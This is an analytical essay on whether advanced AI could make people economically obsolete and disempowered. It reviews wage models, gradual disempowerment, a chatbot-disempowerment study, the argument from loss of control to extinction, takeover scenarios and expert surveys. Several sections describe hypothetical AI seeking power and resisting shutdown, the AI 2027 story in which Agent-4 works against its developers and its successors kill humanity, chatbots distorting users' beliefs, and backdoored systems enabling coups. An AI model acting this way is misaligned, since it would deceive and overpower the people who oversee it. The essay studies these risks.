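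More generally, suppose that a machine needs q units of compute (computing resources) to replicate an hour of someone's work, and that each unit costs c. An employer can then get the same work from a machine for c × q, so in a competitive market the hourly wage w cannot stay above that:

w ≤ c × q

The machine can do an hour of the doctor's counselling in twenty minutes, so q, the machine time that replaces an hour of her work, is a third of an hour. When a machine-hour costs $90, her hourly wage cannot stay above $30. If food and shelter cost her $20 a day and she works ten hours a day, she needs to earn $2 an hour. If a machine-hour costs less than $6, then however good she is at counselling, she cannot earn enough from it to live.

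A law or a loyal employer could keep her wage higher. Cheap machines might also lower her living costs, since they could grow her food and build her house. If those costs fell as fast as the price of compute, she would be no worse off. The outcome depends on how much food an hour of machine work can buy, and that depends on whether anything people need remains scarce when machines are plentiful.

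The usual historical comparison is with horses, which engines replaced almost completely. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people are different because AI systems are not perfect substitutes for them, whereas engines were perfect substitutes for horses. It adds that people can use new technology, and that they own the machines and will spend the proceeds on things other people make. One commenter objected that comparative advantage guarantees work but not a living wage. Ownership seems to be the strongest of these differences, since horses did not own the engines that replaced them. But it provides income from dividends rather than work, and a person who owns nothing is closer to the horse's position.

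### Restrepo's model

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives the most complete account of wages in such an economy. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with a finite amount of compute. He counts the energy and machinery for physical work as part of compute. He assumes that people develop AGI and that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, so workers and compute earn what they add to output, and constant returns to scale, so doubling every input doubles output.

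Restrepo's main distinction is between bottleneck work and supplementary work. An economy cannot grow indefinitely unless its bottleneck work also grows or becomes infinitely valuable. Plausible examples are producing energy, feeding people and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without limiting growth. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics as examples.

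He concludes that machines will eventually do all kinds of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them. Ricardo's principle allows this, although one might expect it to mean that machines specialise in some bottleneck jobs and leave the rest to people. Suppose machines generate electricity while people maintain the grid. If the machines' output grows a thousandfold and the number of people stays the same, most of the new electricity is useless without more maintenance, so some machines would be more useful in maintenance. In Ricardo's terms, when a very large country trades with a small one, the large country can produce both goods, and its own trade-off between them sets the price.

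In the doctor's case, that rate is ten scans per patient, the highest the machine's owner would accept. She therefore receives the entire gain from trade, but that may still be too little to live on.

Once machines can do all the bottleneck work, compute and labour no longer multiply each other's output. They simply add up. In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck, output is:

Y = A × (Q + H)

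Here Q is the supply of compute, H is the compute needed to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. Someone whose hour of work would take q units to replicate earns A × q, which is the wage ceiling from the doctor's example with A as the price of compute. People in supplementary jobs that are not automated earn less than their ceiling, because otherwise automating those jobs would be profitable too.

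Labour's share of income in this version is H ÷ (Q + H), which approaches zero as compute grows. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most about 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Ten billion brains at that rate would perform 10²⁸, so labour would earn one part in 10²⁶ of all income. We are still far from this, since the world's computers in about 2023 could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and eight billion brains would perform 80,000 times as many even on a low estimate of 10¹⁶ each.

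Workers can still earn good wages from a tiny share of a huge economy. In the model, A settles at a positive level however much compute there is, so wages level off instead of collapsing. Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below what they were before AI. His argument imagines a group of workers with a representative mix of skills moving to a zone without AI and producing things as people used to. If they produced more there than they had added to the AI economy, the move would raise total output, so it would already have happened in a competitive market. They must therefore earn at least as much in the AI economy as they could in the zone. He concludes that AGI changes the value of human skills without making them obsolete.

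The proof concerns workers as a group, so individual workers can still end up worse off. If better algorithms suddenly let machines do the last task in which a person's skill was scarce, that person's wage drops at once. If a shortage of compute holds automation back instead, wages change gradually and people have time to change jobs.

In *Discussion*, their published comment on the paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) note that the comparison begins from an economy with no automation. Workers today earn more because of the machines they use, so full automation could make them worse off than they are now even if it left them better off than their ancestors. Thompson et al. also point out that wages have historically fallen when machines took over workers' most expert tasks, and that the owners of AI firms might gain enough political power to pay workers less than they contribute.

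They are also unsure that compute will keep growing. Microprocessors improved by 52 percent a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018, although the parallel chips used for AI have kept improving for longer. If compute stayed expensive, people might keep their jobs long after machines could do them. Thompson and colleagues cite an analysis which found that, for tasks computer vision can already perform, employing people would remain worthwhile for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

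### Scarce land

Restrepo acknowledges another weakness in the proof, which is that a zone without AI would have to compete with the machines for land and energy.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* shows how a fixed supply of land can push wages down. Suppose output depends on technology, labour, capital and land in this way:

output = technology × labour^0.6 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1

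The exponents are invented, but they add up to one, so doubling labour, capital and land doubles output. The wage is what one more worker adds to output, which is proportional to technology × labour^−0.4 × capital^0.3 × land^0.1. If machines that can replace workers increase the labour supply a thousandfold, and capital also grows a thousandfold, the wage falls by about half (1000^−0.1 ≈ 0.5). Technology would have to become about twice as productive to keep wages where they were.

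Advancing technology might well keep wages rising after AGI, because the machines that do people's jobs would also do research. The essay argues that wages could plausibly rise for many years, but probably not indefinitely. Productivity growth of only 1 percent a year would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Technological progress must slow down at some point, and the scarcity of land and energy would then push wages down.

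Before the Industrial Revolution, wages could not stay below what a person needed to survive, because workers starved and the survivors' labor became more valuable. A machine that can replace the dead workers removes this floor. The lowest sustainable wage becomes the cost of running the machine, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person. In Moravec's scenario, robots price people out of existence in much the same way. The author guesses that there is about a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within twenty years, based on judgment rather than the model.

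Restrepo replies that AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and rents together would still rise, and people own the land just as they own their labour. This is true of people as a whole, but a farmer who owns her field could eat well from it or sell it for a fortune, while her tenant could do neither. Economic obsolescence is dangerous mainly to people who have only their work to sell, as most people do today.

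### Whether people will pay for the human touch

Restrepo thinks enough compute can overcome most preferences for things made or done by humans, though some hope these preferences will last. He asks whether a patient would really insist on a human therapist if an AI matched the best in the world, knew the patient perfectly, never got tired and was available at any hour. He also asks whether parents would refuse the best treatment for a sick child because it lacked the human touch. In his model, a preference for people raises the amount of compute needed to replace them, so it raises the ceiling on their wages but doesn't remove it.

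This argument is persuasive for medicine but much less so for sport. Thompson and colleagues point out that spectators value an athlete's struggle and achievement, which compute cannot supply. A machine that ran 100 metres in three seconds would just be a vehicle. If people want the work partly because a human did it, no amount of compute can replicate it, and the ceiling disappears.

A preference for human-made things could be worth a lot of money. If people spent 5 percent of their income on things they valued for being human-made, and the economy grew to twenty times its present size, that spending would equal all of today's income. Labour's share of income would stop at 5 percent instead of falling to zero.

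But people would have to keep preferring human work even as the price difference grew. Buyers would need to know that a person had done the work, which is easier to verify at a stadium than with a novel. They would also need an income, and if most people had no wages or property, the customers would mostly be the owners of machines. The money would also have to reach more than a few stars, and football fans, who pay to watch the best players in the world, would not pay a billion people to play.

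Paying waiters, hairdressers and carers could spread the money among more people, but a cheaper and better machine would tempt many of their customers. The doctor would probably keep some patients who mainly wanted her company and lose those who mainly wanted to get well. Demand for human contact is a good reason to doubt that labour will become worthless, but it doesn't show that billions of people could earn a living from it.

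### Losing influence without a takeover

Workers can also strike, quit or take their skills elsewhere, so if they lost their economic value, they would lose influence as well as money. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humanity could lose control over the future this way, even if AI improved slowly and no machine ever tried to seize power.

Their argument starts from the fact that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well, partly because they cannot function without people. A shop sells coffee because customers have money to pay for it, and customers have money mostly because somebody pays them to work. In the United States, consumers account for about 70 percent of spending, and labour has received about 60 percent of national income for over a century. Markets meet demand whether or not it is moral, and they supply even trafficked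 human beings where people will pay for them.

A state needs people to pay taxes, fight its wars and carry out its orders. Governments extended schooling and the vote partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. Even a dictator depends on guards who might refuse to shoot. Oil states, which can fund themselves without taxing their citizens much, tend to be less accountable to them.

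Culture depends on people too, because beliefs and customs have always needed human minds to carry them. A harmful belief or custom can last for centuries, but if it ruins a community, it usually disappears with that community.

Machines that replace people would weaken all these ties. Companies that insisted on human oversight would lose business to faster rivals without it. Governments could live on taxes from AI firms and use automated police that would never refuse an order and might predict protests. AI systems would write and recommend most of what people read, and would increasingly be the readers too, so ideas could spread without benefiting any human.

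One small example of an idea that spreads easily through machines is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their stories became part of the training data for later models, and other companies' models can now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. The harm was minor, but nobody planned for the personality to spread.

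If wages collapse, the state could tax AI companies to pay everyone a comfortable income. This would prevent hunger, but citizens would lose the leverage they had when the state needed their taxes, and their dependence on its payments would give the state leverage over them. The AI companies could also spend their profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, as tobacco companies did for decades. If the government tried to protect people from manipulation by regulating what they see, it would gain still more power over the voters who are supposed to control it.

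Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a harsher outcome. In relative disempowerment, people are richer than ever but control less and less of what happens. They compare this with many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before, even though the surrounding societies have marginalized those cultures. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. At best, they live like cattle on an industrial farm, fed and housed by a system they neither understand nor influence.

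This provides an economic mechanism for the drift Kaczynski described. It also explains why alignment might not be enough. Even if every AI system did exactly what its operator asked, competition among the operators could still produce a world none of them would have chosen.

But an economy run by obedient machines would presumably go on serving the machines' owners, so humanity as a whole would keep its influence even though most people would have lost theirs. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to oversee, and that some might effectively own themselves. Perhaps so, but it is hard to see why every owner would lose control, especially owners with good AI advisers. The comparison with oil states is also imperfect. Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, though it was one long before it found oil.

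### Whether people would resist

The slide also depends on people not stopping it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that this and similar scenarios treat technology as the driver of history and people as passive. In his view, they assume that each loss of human influence leads to another and that none provokes a reaction that reverses it. They largely leave out strikes, mass movements and political conflict.

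He thinks people will respond to what they believe AI is doing, whether or not they are right. If enough customers believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence might set off a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before any superintelligence existed. He also borrows from Alex Roland, a historian of military technology, the idea that an invention opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it. Different countries might adopt the technology at different speeds or abandon it.

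The criticism is fair, but it does not refute the scenario. Kulveit and colleagues do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate to stop the process, and they answer that the companies and states that gain from it would use their growing power to defeat the opposition. A general strike also puts pressure on a government only if the government needs the strikers. Resistance is most likely to work while people are still needed, but that is also when the harm is hardest to see. Jedlička is right that the outcome is open, but he gives no reason to think the resisters would usually win. A panicky upheaval could also leave people with less control than before.

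### Disempowerment in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about smaller losses of control, from an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. The two lead authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and two of their co-authors helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

On one account, a conversation with a chatbot is disempowering to the extent that it leaves a person with false beliefs, with value judgments that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. For example, if someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest, the chatbot might wrongly convince him that the forest is scrubland, pressure him into treating nature as less important than he believes it is, or draft a public comment that misstates his view. Losing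 a skill doesn't count by itself. A driver who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where she wants.

The researchers could not see what users truly valued or what they did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable Claude model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test set, more than 95 percent of its ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That standard is lenient, because a program that rated every conversation "mild" would fail it only on the severe ones.

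About 0.076 percent of conversations, or one in 1,300, had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion that government agents were following him. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was less common, but each still occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, the first rate would mean about 76,000 severe cases.

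The rate varied widely by subject. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health, and less than 1 percent of those about software development, which made up about 40 percent of all use.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually occurred. In 0.048 percent of conversations, they found people adopting distorted beliefs, and in 0.018 percent, taking actions that did not fit their values. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never tell it.

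In a separate set of conversations on which users had given feedback, moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, and the kind of user who leaves feedback may have changed. Users in this set also gave a thumbs-up to the potentially disempowering conversations more often than to conversations in general.

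The approval matters more for gradual disempowerment than the rates do, because it suggests that people may not resist a loss of control that feels like good service. That counts somewhat against Jedlička's expectation of a backlash, though people could later regret what they approved of at the time. The study measured whether individuals believed, judged and acted for themselves, but not whether people were losing control of governments or markets, which could happen even in a society of clear-headed individuals.

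### The argument from loss of control to extinction

People might also lose control suddenly and then die. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith set out a well-known argument in 2022 about AI systems that seek power, and Sienicki and Sienicki examine what would have to go wrong for AI to end humanity. Drawing on both, the case for extinction runs roughly as follows:

1. People will build AI systems that can plan and act well enough to overpower humanity.
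2. They will give some of these systems the freedom and access to act in the world.
3. At least one of these systems will have goals that conflict with human interests.
4. It will try to gain resources and avoid shutdown, because both help it to achieve its goals.
5. People will fail to stop it in time.
6. It will then cause the death of every human being, deliberately or as a side effect.

Machines far more intelligent than people may still be unable to overpower them, because large effects also require resources, authority and the cooperation of others. A system can be superb at mathematics and have no influence beyond its users. This is a strong objection to inferring danger from test scores. It is weaker against a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which would also be better than people at persuasion and strategy, and so at gaining the resources, authority and cooperation it lacked.

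People could limit such a system's access and require human approval for anything irreversible. But operators often grant broad access because it makes a system more useful, and a system with that access would not need to escape. Even a system that only produces text can have large effects if people act on what it writes. Restricting access would probably work for anyone who did it consistently, but it would be hard to get every competitor to do so.

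The evidence for conflicting goals comes mostly from present systems, which sometimes pursue a badly specified objective or behave strangely in unfamiliar conditions. These failures prove that designers make mistakes, but not that a superintelligence would have a lasting goal that people could not live with. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, add that our failure to understand how a model works is no evidence that it has a strategy of its own. However, a machine would not have to hate anyone for its goals to conflict with ours. A goal that leaves out something people need could be enough, if the machine pursued it with sufficient power.

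A capable system will not necessarily seek power. Resources and continued operation help with many goals, as Bostrom and Omohundro argued, but how far a system pursues them depends on its task and constraints. A system with a report to finish by Friday gains little from seizing the electricity grid. One ambitious system among thousands would be enough to endanger people, but the others might help people stop it.

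Several safeguards could stop a dangerous system. Its designers might correct its goals, testers might discover what it can do, restrictions might contain it, regulators might forbid its release, and operators might shut it down. Societies have also learned to manage aircraft and nuclear power. Suppose each of the five safeguards failed one time in ten (an invented figure, since Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability). If they failed independently, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. But a race between companies could weaken all five at once, and if they always failed together, the chance of all five failing would be one in ten. The authority to shut a system down may also be of little use if a country's hospitals cannot run without that system.

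The hardest step is from losing control to the death of everyone. People live on every continent and on remote islands, and some of them depend very little on modern infrastructure. A catastrophe that destroyed every government would still leave survivors unless something went on to eliminate them. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate the chance of a catastrophe from the chance that it becomes permanent:

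P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(no recovery, given catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

If a catastrophe had a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it happened, a one in five chance of leading to a permanent outcome, catastrophes would add 2 percentage points to the total. Gradual disempowerment belongs in the last term because it might never involve a catastrophe.

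A hostile superintelligence would be worse than an ordinary catastrophe, since it could hunt for survivors and prevent them from rebuilding. An indifferent one might use up the land and energy people need, an extreme case of the scarcity argument about wages. But once a machine had secure control of the planet, people would no longer pose much of a threat to it, and keeping some of them alive might take very few of its resources. Someone could therefore accept the first five claims and still expect humanity to survive, though without ever regaining power.

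## Whether humans could be both godlike and obsolete

A person can have every wish granted and still have nothing useful to do. The small-town doctor would be in that position if an obedient superintelligence cured whomever she asked it to cure. She would have more power over disease than any doctor in history, and nobody would need her to practise medicine. Whether people can be godlike and obsolete at once depends on three questions:

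- Do people get what they want?
- Do people steer, in the sense of deciding what happens?
- Does what happens still depend on people's effort?

Someone with godlike power gets what she wants and steers. If she is obsolete as a worker, her effort no longer matters, but she can still have both of those things. If she is obsolete as a decision-maker, she doesn't steer, so she isn't godlike however well she lives. (Enhancement might make people godlike without making them obsolete at all, because they would do the work themselves.)

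Steering is the hardest of these to judge. A contributor to Imagining the Digital Future, writing about the world in 2040, asks whether humans will be able to say "no" to AI. This is a good test, because people steer if they can overrule a machine that disagrees with them, but not if it grants only the requests it already approves of.

### The monarch and the pet

Imagine a queen whose minister does everything she wishes. He collects the taxes, builds the roads and wins the wars, none of which she could do herself. When she wants peace with a neighbouring country, he makes it even though he thinks it is a mistake.

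A well-kept spaniel eats good food, sleeps by the fire and sees a vet more often than many people see a doctor. It has some influence over its owner, who takes it out when it scratches at the door. But the owner won't give it chocolate, which is poisonous to dogs, even when it wants some. The owner also decides whether it may have puppies, and breeders decided long ago what spaniels would enjoy.

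Humans looked after by a superintelligence could be like a queen with servants or like a pet spaniel. The two are equally comfortable and idle on most days, but when they disagree with whoever looks after them, the queen gets her way and the spaniel does not. A wise guardian might look after people better than they would look after themselves, just as an owner is right to keep chocolate from a dog. This is the best argument for being a pet, but a pet can do nothing if its owner stops being kind.

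The queen could become a pet even if she never lost an argument and all her wishes came true. At first she reads every report and makes every decision. The reports grow longer and the minister's advice is always good, so she begins to sign whatever he gives her. Later he also chooses what she hears about, and she comes to want only what he had already planned. By then the generals take their orders from him. The law still allows her to dismiss him, but nobody would carry out the order. She never finds this out because she never tries.

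Something similar happened to the Merovingian kings of the Franks. Their mayors of the palace began as managers of the royal household and ended up running the kingdom, while the kings kept the title. In 751 the mayor Pepin the Short asked the pope whether a king without power should remain king. The pope said he should not, and Pepin sent the last Merovingian to a monastery.

It would be harder for humans to go from pet to monarch. Regents have often handed power to a child king when he grew up, but usually because custom and the nobles left them little choice. A superintelligence that ruled people for their own good might also hand over power, but nobody could force it to.

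### Tegmark's twelve scenarios

The physicist Max Tegmark describes twelve possible futures in his book *Life 3.0* (2017). *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each in a line or two. The table below gives answers to the three questions for each future, though some of the answers are debatable.

| Scenario | What happens | Do people get what they want? | Do people steer? | Does it take human effort? |
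| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Yes, if they own enough | Only their own affairs | No |
| Benevolent Dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, and most people approve | Mostly | No | No |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads abolish property and have a guaranteed income | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
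| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents any other and interferes as little as it can | Partly | Yes, except over superintelligence | A little |
| Protector God | A hidden AI makes people happy and preserves their feeling of control | Yes | They feel that they do | Unclear |
| Enslaved God | People confine a superintelligence and use it | Depends on its controllers | Its controllers do | No |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humanity | No | No | No |
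| Descendants | AIs replace people, who regard them as worthy heirs | In a sense | No | No |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some people, who lament their fate | No | No | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans the research | Some do | The state's rulers do | Yes |
| Reversion | People go back to living much as the Amish do | Only simple things | Yes | Yes |
| Self-destruction | Humanity wipes itself out before building a superintelligence | No | Nobody is left | Nobody is left |

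Eight of these futures contain a superintelligence, and people control it only in Enslaved God. Like the queen, the people who control it are both godlike and obsolete. People are pets in both Benevolent Dictator and Zookeeper, and the main difference is how well they are treated.

Four scenarios are hard to classify. In Protector God, many people doubt that the AI exists, so they could hardly overrule it. The doctor might spend ten years finding a cure without learning that her effort was necessary only because the AI withheld what it could have given her on the first day.

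In Libertarian Utopia, people control their own households but not the wider world, which superintelligences shape. In Egalitarian Utopia, nobody has an incentive to build a superintelligence, according to Innovation Vista's summary of the book. Cyborgs and uploads may therefore do the difficult work, and human effort is still necessary if they count as human. Descendants is the strangest case, because people die out but feel about their successors as proud parents feel about a gifted child. They get something they want, although they don't live to see most of it.

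Globaia's *How It Could Go* maps 26 futures by how much control people keep and how well off they are. People give up control in most of them, but these are futures that writers have imagined, so the count is little evidence of what is likely. The map also doesn't measure human effort, so it can't distinguish a future where people are in control, well off and idle from one where they are in control, well off and still work.

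### Survival stories and doctrines

Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, all philosophers, classify futures by how humanity survives. Their paper *AI Survival Stories* describes four ways in which people could last for the next few thousand years:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
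- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals don't lead it to destroy people.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that would destroy them.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has an even chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. Someone who gives each story a 10 percent chance should put destruction at 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, and someone who gives each 90 percent should put it at one in 10,000. The three philosophers offer these figures as illustrations, which show how quickly disagreements about each story multiply.

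Under either plateau, people keep working and making decisions much as they do now. Oversight would keep people in charge. Alignment, in this sense, settles none of the three questions, because it only requires the machines to be indifferent to people. The machines might leave for space and grant nobody's wishes, although AI companies would then presumably build others that the companies could use. Or the machines might rule the Earth and leave people in a kind of wildlife refuge, where some people might come to worship them.

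Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne do not count it as survival if people can no longer make meaningful choices, but they do count a future in which AI governs and people keep a good deal of freedom in their personal lives. The distinction between running one's own life and running the world is useful, but it puts the queen and a well-treated pet in the same category. Their four stories also don't cover whether the survivors work or who gets the benefits.

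Their main objection to oversight also applies to the queen, because small risks add up over a long reign. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing control for good, she has a 90 percent chance of keeping it for a century, but only a 37 percent chance for a thousand years and 5 percent for three thousand. The risk might fall as safeguards improve. If it halved every century, she would have about an 82 percent chance of never losing control. The philosophers expect the risk to fluctuate instead, since new abilities will sometimes arrive before the safeguards against them.

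Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, classify expert views. Under the dominance doctrine, whoever first builds a superintelligence will be able to control it and overpower everyone else, leaving a few people in charge. Under the extinction doctrine, humanity loses control of the superintelligence and then dies out or remains powerless forever. Under the replacement doctrine, machines take over much of people's work without overturning the economy or the system of separate states, so people still have some control, if only as owners and consumers.

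These categories deal more with power than with how people would live. The replacement doctrine includes both optimists who expect more jobs and people who expect hardly any to remain. None of the three categories fits well with a superintelligence that everyone controlled and benefited from, which is roughly what Zuckerberg promises.

The two classifications also differ on a benevolent AI dictator that left people's private lives alone. Cappelen and his colleagues would count this as survival. Amadori and colleagues would place it under the extinction doctrine, because they consider permanent subjugation similar in magnitude to extinction. More evidence about AI would not settle the disagreement, which is about how much it matters that people are in control.

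### A few gods and billions of useless people

The queen is one person, but humanity is more than eight billion people. A future in which "people" steer could be one in which a dozen of them do. In his book *Homo Deus*, Harari argues that technology may turn a few people into superhumans and make most of the others useless. His argument appears in an excerpt, Harari (2017), in *The rise of the useless class*, and in a talk, Harari (2017), in *Homo Deus*. It runs roughly as follows:

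1. People are biological algorithms, and what an algorithm can calculate does not depend on what it is made of. So there is no reason to think that any human ability will always be beyond machines.
2. To take a job, a machine only has to be better at the few abilities that the job requires. Most people may therefore become unemployable, even if new kinds of job appear.
3. Governments and elites that no longer need workers and soldiers will lose their incentive to pay for ordinary people's health and education.
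4. Bioengineering and brain implants will make it possible to raise people's abilities far above the normal level, at first at a high price.
5. So the rich may become a superior biological caste, while most people have no economic or military value and therefore no political power.

The first step shows at most that machines could do any job, not that they will do it cheaply, and the second depends on the arguments about wages. The point about incentives is also part of the case for gradual disempowerment. Harari supports it by noting that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built schools and hospitals, and not out of kindness. But his 2017 claim that most people were already useless to armies was at least premature. Russia and Ukraine have since fought a long war with hundreds of thousands of ordinary soldiers as well as great numbers of drones.

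The usual objection is that new technology becomes cheaper and spreads, as antibiotics and vaccines did, reaching the rich first and then nearly everyone. In a conversation published by Edge, Harari replies that medicine spread in the 20th century for peculiar reasons that may not recur. He adds that healing returns a sick person to a norm, but upgrading has no natural stopping point. The rich could therefore buy each new improvement before everyone else had the previous one.

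But falling prices can spread a technology even if nobody in power needs the people who receive it. Mobile phones reached poor countries because companies wanted customers. If an enhancement cost $100,000 at first and its price halved every three years, it would cost about $100 after thirty years. A charity could then afford to give it to many people. The more serious danger is that the elite would use those thirty years to make its lead permanent.

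Times Higher Education's review of *Homo Deus* objects that technology has always spread unequally, and that Harari is therefore describing an old pattern on a larger scale. Its example is HIV, which Western medicine can manage but which the reviewer calls a death sentence in Africa. The history of HIV treatment is a good test of Harari's argument. The price of the drugs fell from more than $10,000 a year per patient in 2000 to under $100. From 2003 the American government paid for millions of Africans to receive the drugs, although it didn't need these people as workers or soldiers. In 2025 it abruptly froze much of its foreign aid, which interrupted treatment for some of them.

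So the powerful do sometimes help people they don't need, but those people can't make them continue. Harari makes much the same point in *We can witness the most unequal societies in history*, an article of his that Madan reprinted. He thinks an elite might show goodwill for a few decades and then, in a crisis, be tempted to abandon the people it doesn't need. He expects countries with strong welfare states, such as Britain, to do better than Brazil or India. He also warns that an AI cleverer than its owners could make the elite redundant too.

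### How a few people could take control

A dictator who controlled a superintelligence would not have to worry about guards who refuse to shoot. Amadori and colleagues warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls the system subverts the existing government. That person need not be officially in charge, since an engineer might have built in a back door or a secret loyalty. This is a problem for the dominance doctrine even in its most hopeful form, where democracies build superintelligence first, because whoever controlled the system could still overthrow the democracy that built it.

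The contributor who asked whether humans can say "no" to AI also asked whether AI can say "no" to humans. A machine that refused a dictator's illegal orders would do what a disobedient guard does now, but it could also refuse an elected government, perhaps because it had misunderstood the law. Protection against tyrants may therefore reduce everyone else's control too, and nobody yet knows how to build a machine that would refuse only the right people.

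### Who steers in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a forecast in story form that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, has two endings that illustrate these problems. Researchers at a fictional AI company find evidence that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. A small committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears that China will catch up. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. Agent-5 is so useful and charming that, in a passage Amadori and colleagues quote, losing it would feel to its users like working without a laptop "plus being abandoned by your best friend". People give it more and more authority, and for a while they prosper. Eventually the machines no longer need people and kill them with biological weapons.

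In this story, people lose control long before they stop getting what they want. While the economy is booming, an ordinary citizen could easily believe that humanity had become godlike. After the killing, the machines keep some bioengineered creatures that resemble humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. These creatures get everything they want because the machines designed them to want it. They sit in something like an office, read about what is going on and excitedly approve of all of it.

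In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, the committee stops using the AI Agent-4, brings in outside researchers and builds systems whose reasoning people can follow. The resulting superintelligence is obedient. It cures diseases and ends poverty, and most people live comfortably without needing to work. Humanity is then both godlike and obsolete, but the committee controls the machines.

The committee allows a mostly fair election in 2028. Kokotajlo and his colleagues admit that this arrangement cannot last, because voters will eventually realise how much power the committee has and demand it back. The committee must then either give up control or use the machines to end democracy, and it could probably keep its power indefinitely if it chose to.

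## Which outcomes experts and literature surveys think likely

A story like *AI 2027* can make an outcome easy to imagine without making it likely, so several groups have asked specialists for probabilities. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or something comparable range from far below 1 percent to 95 percent. Much of this spread depends on who answered and how the question was worded.

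### AI researchers in 2023

In October 2023 AI Impacts, a research project in Berkeley, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading venues for AI research. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe how it worked. One question told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point, and to divide 100 percent among five possible long-run effects on humanity. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary of the results, gives these figures from 2,704 answers:

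| Long-run effect on humanity | Median | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing | 10% | 23% |
| More good than bad | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| More bad than good | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 5% | 9% |

The median is the middle answer, and the mean is the ordinary average, which a few extreme answers can pull a long way. If nine people say 5 percent and a tenth says 95, the median is 5 percent and the mean is 14. (The medians in the table don't add up to 100, because the person in the middle on one line need not be in the middle on the next.)

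On average, researchers gave a good outcome a 52 percent chance and a bad one 27 percent. But 64 percent gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more, and 59 percent of the pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5 percent chance.

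Each respondent also answered one of three questions about extinction. The simplest, which 1,321 people answered, was how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. The question had no deadline, so it included disasters centuries from now.

None of these questions mentions superintelligence, but another came close. Grace and colleagues asked how soon after high-level machine intelligence there would be machines vastly better than people in every profession. The median respondent gave this a 10 percent chance within two years and a 60 percent chance within thirty. So the typical researcher thought something like superintelligence would probably follow within thirty years, but probably not within two.

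Taking actions to gain power was the only one of eleven traits that the median respondent gave less than an even chance of appearing in some leading AI systems in 2043. This is only weak evidence against the fourth step of the argument for extinction, in which a machine tries to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because the argument needs only one such machine and a probability below 50% can still be large.

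### How wording changes the answers

Researchers gave high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, an even chance of arriving by 2047, but gave the automation of every occupation an even chance only by 2116. These forecasts seem inconsistent, because a job is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do all the tasks should be able to do all the jobs. Human labour could be obsolete before today's young workers retire, or only after almost everyone now alive has died, depending on which forecast one uses.

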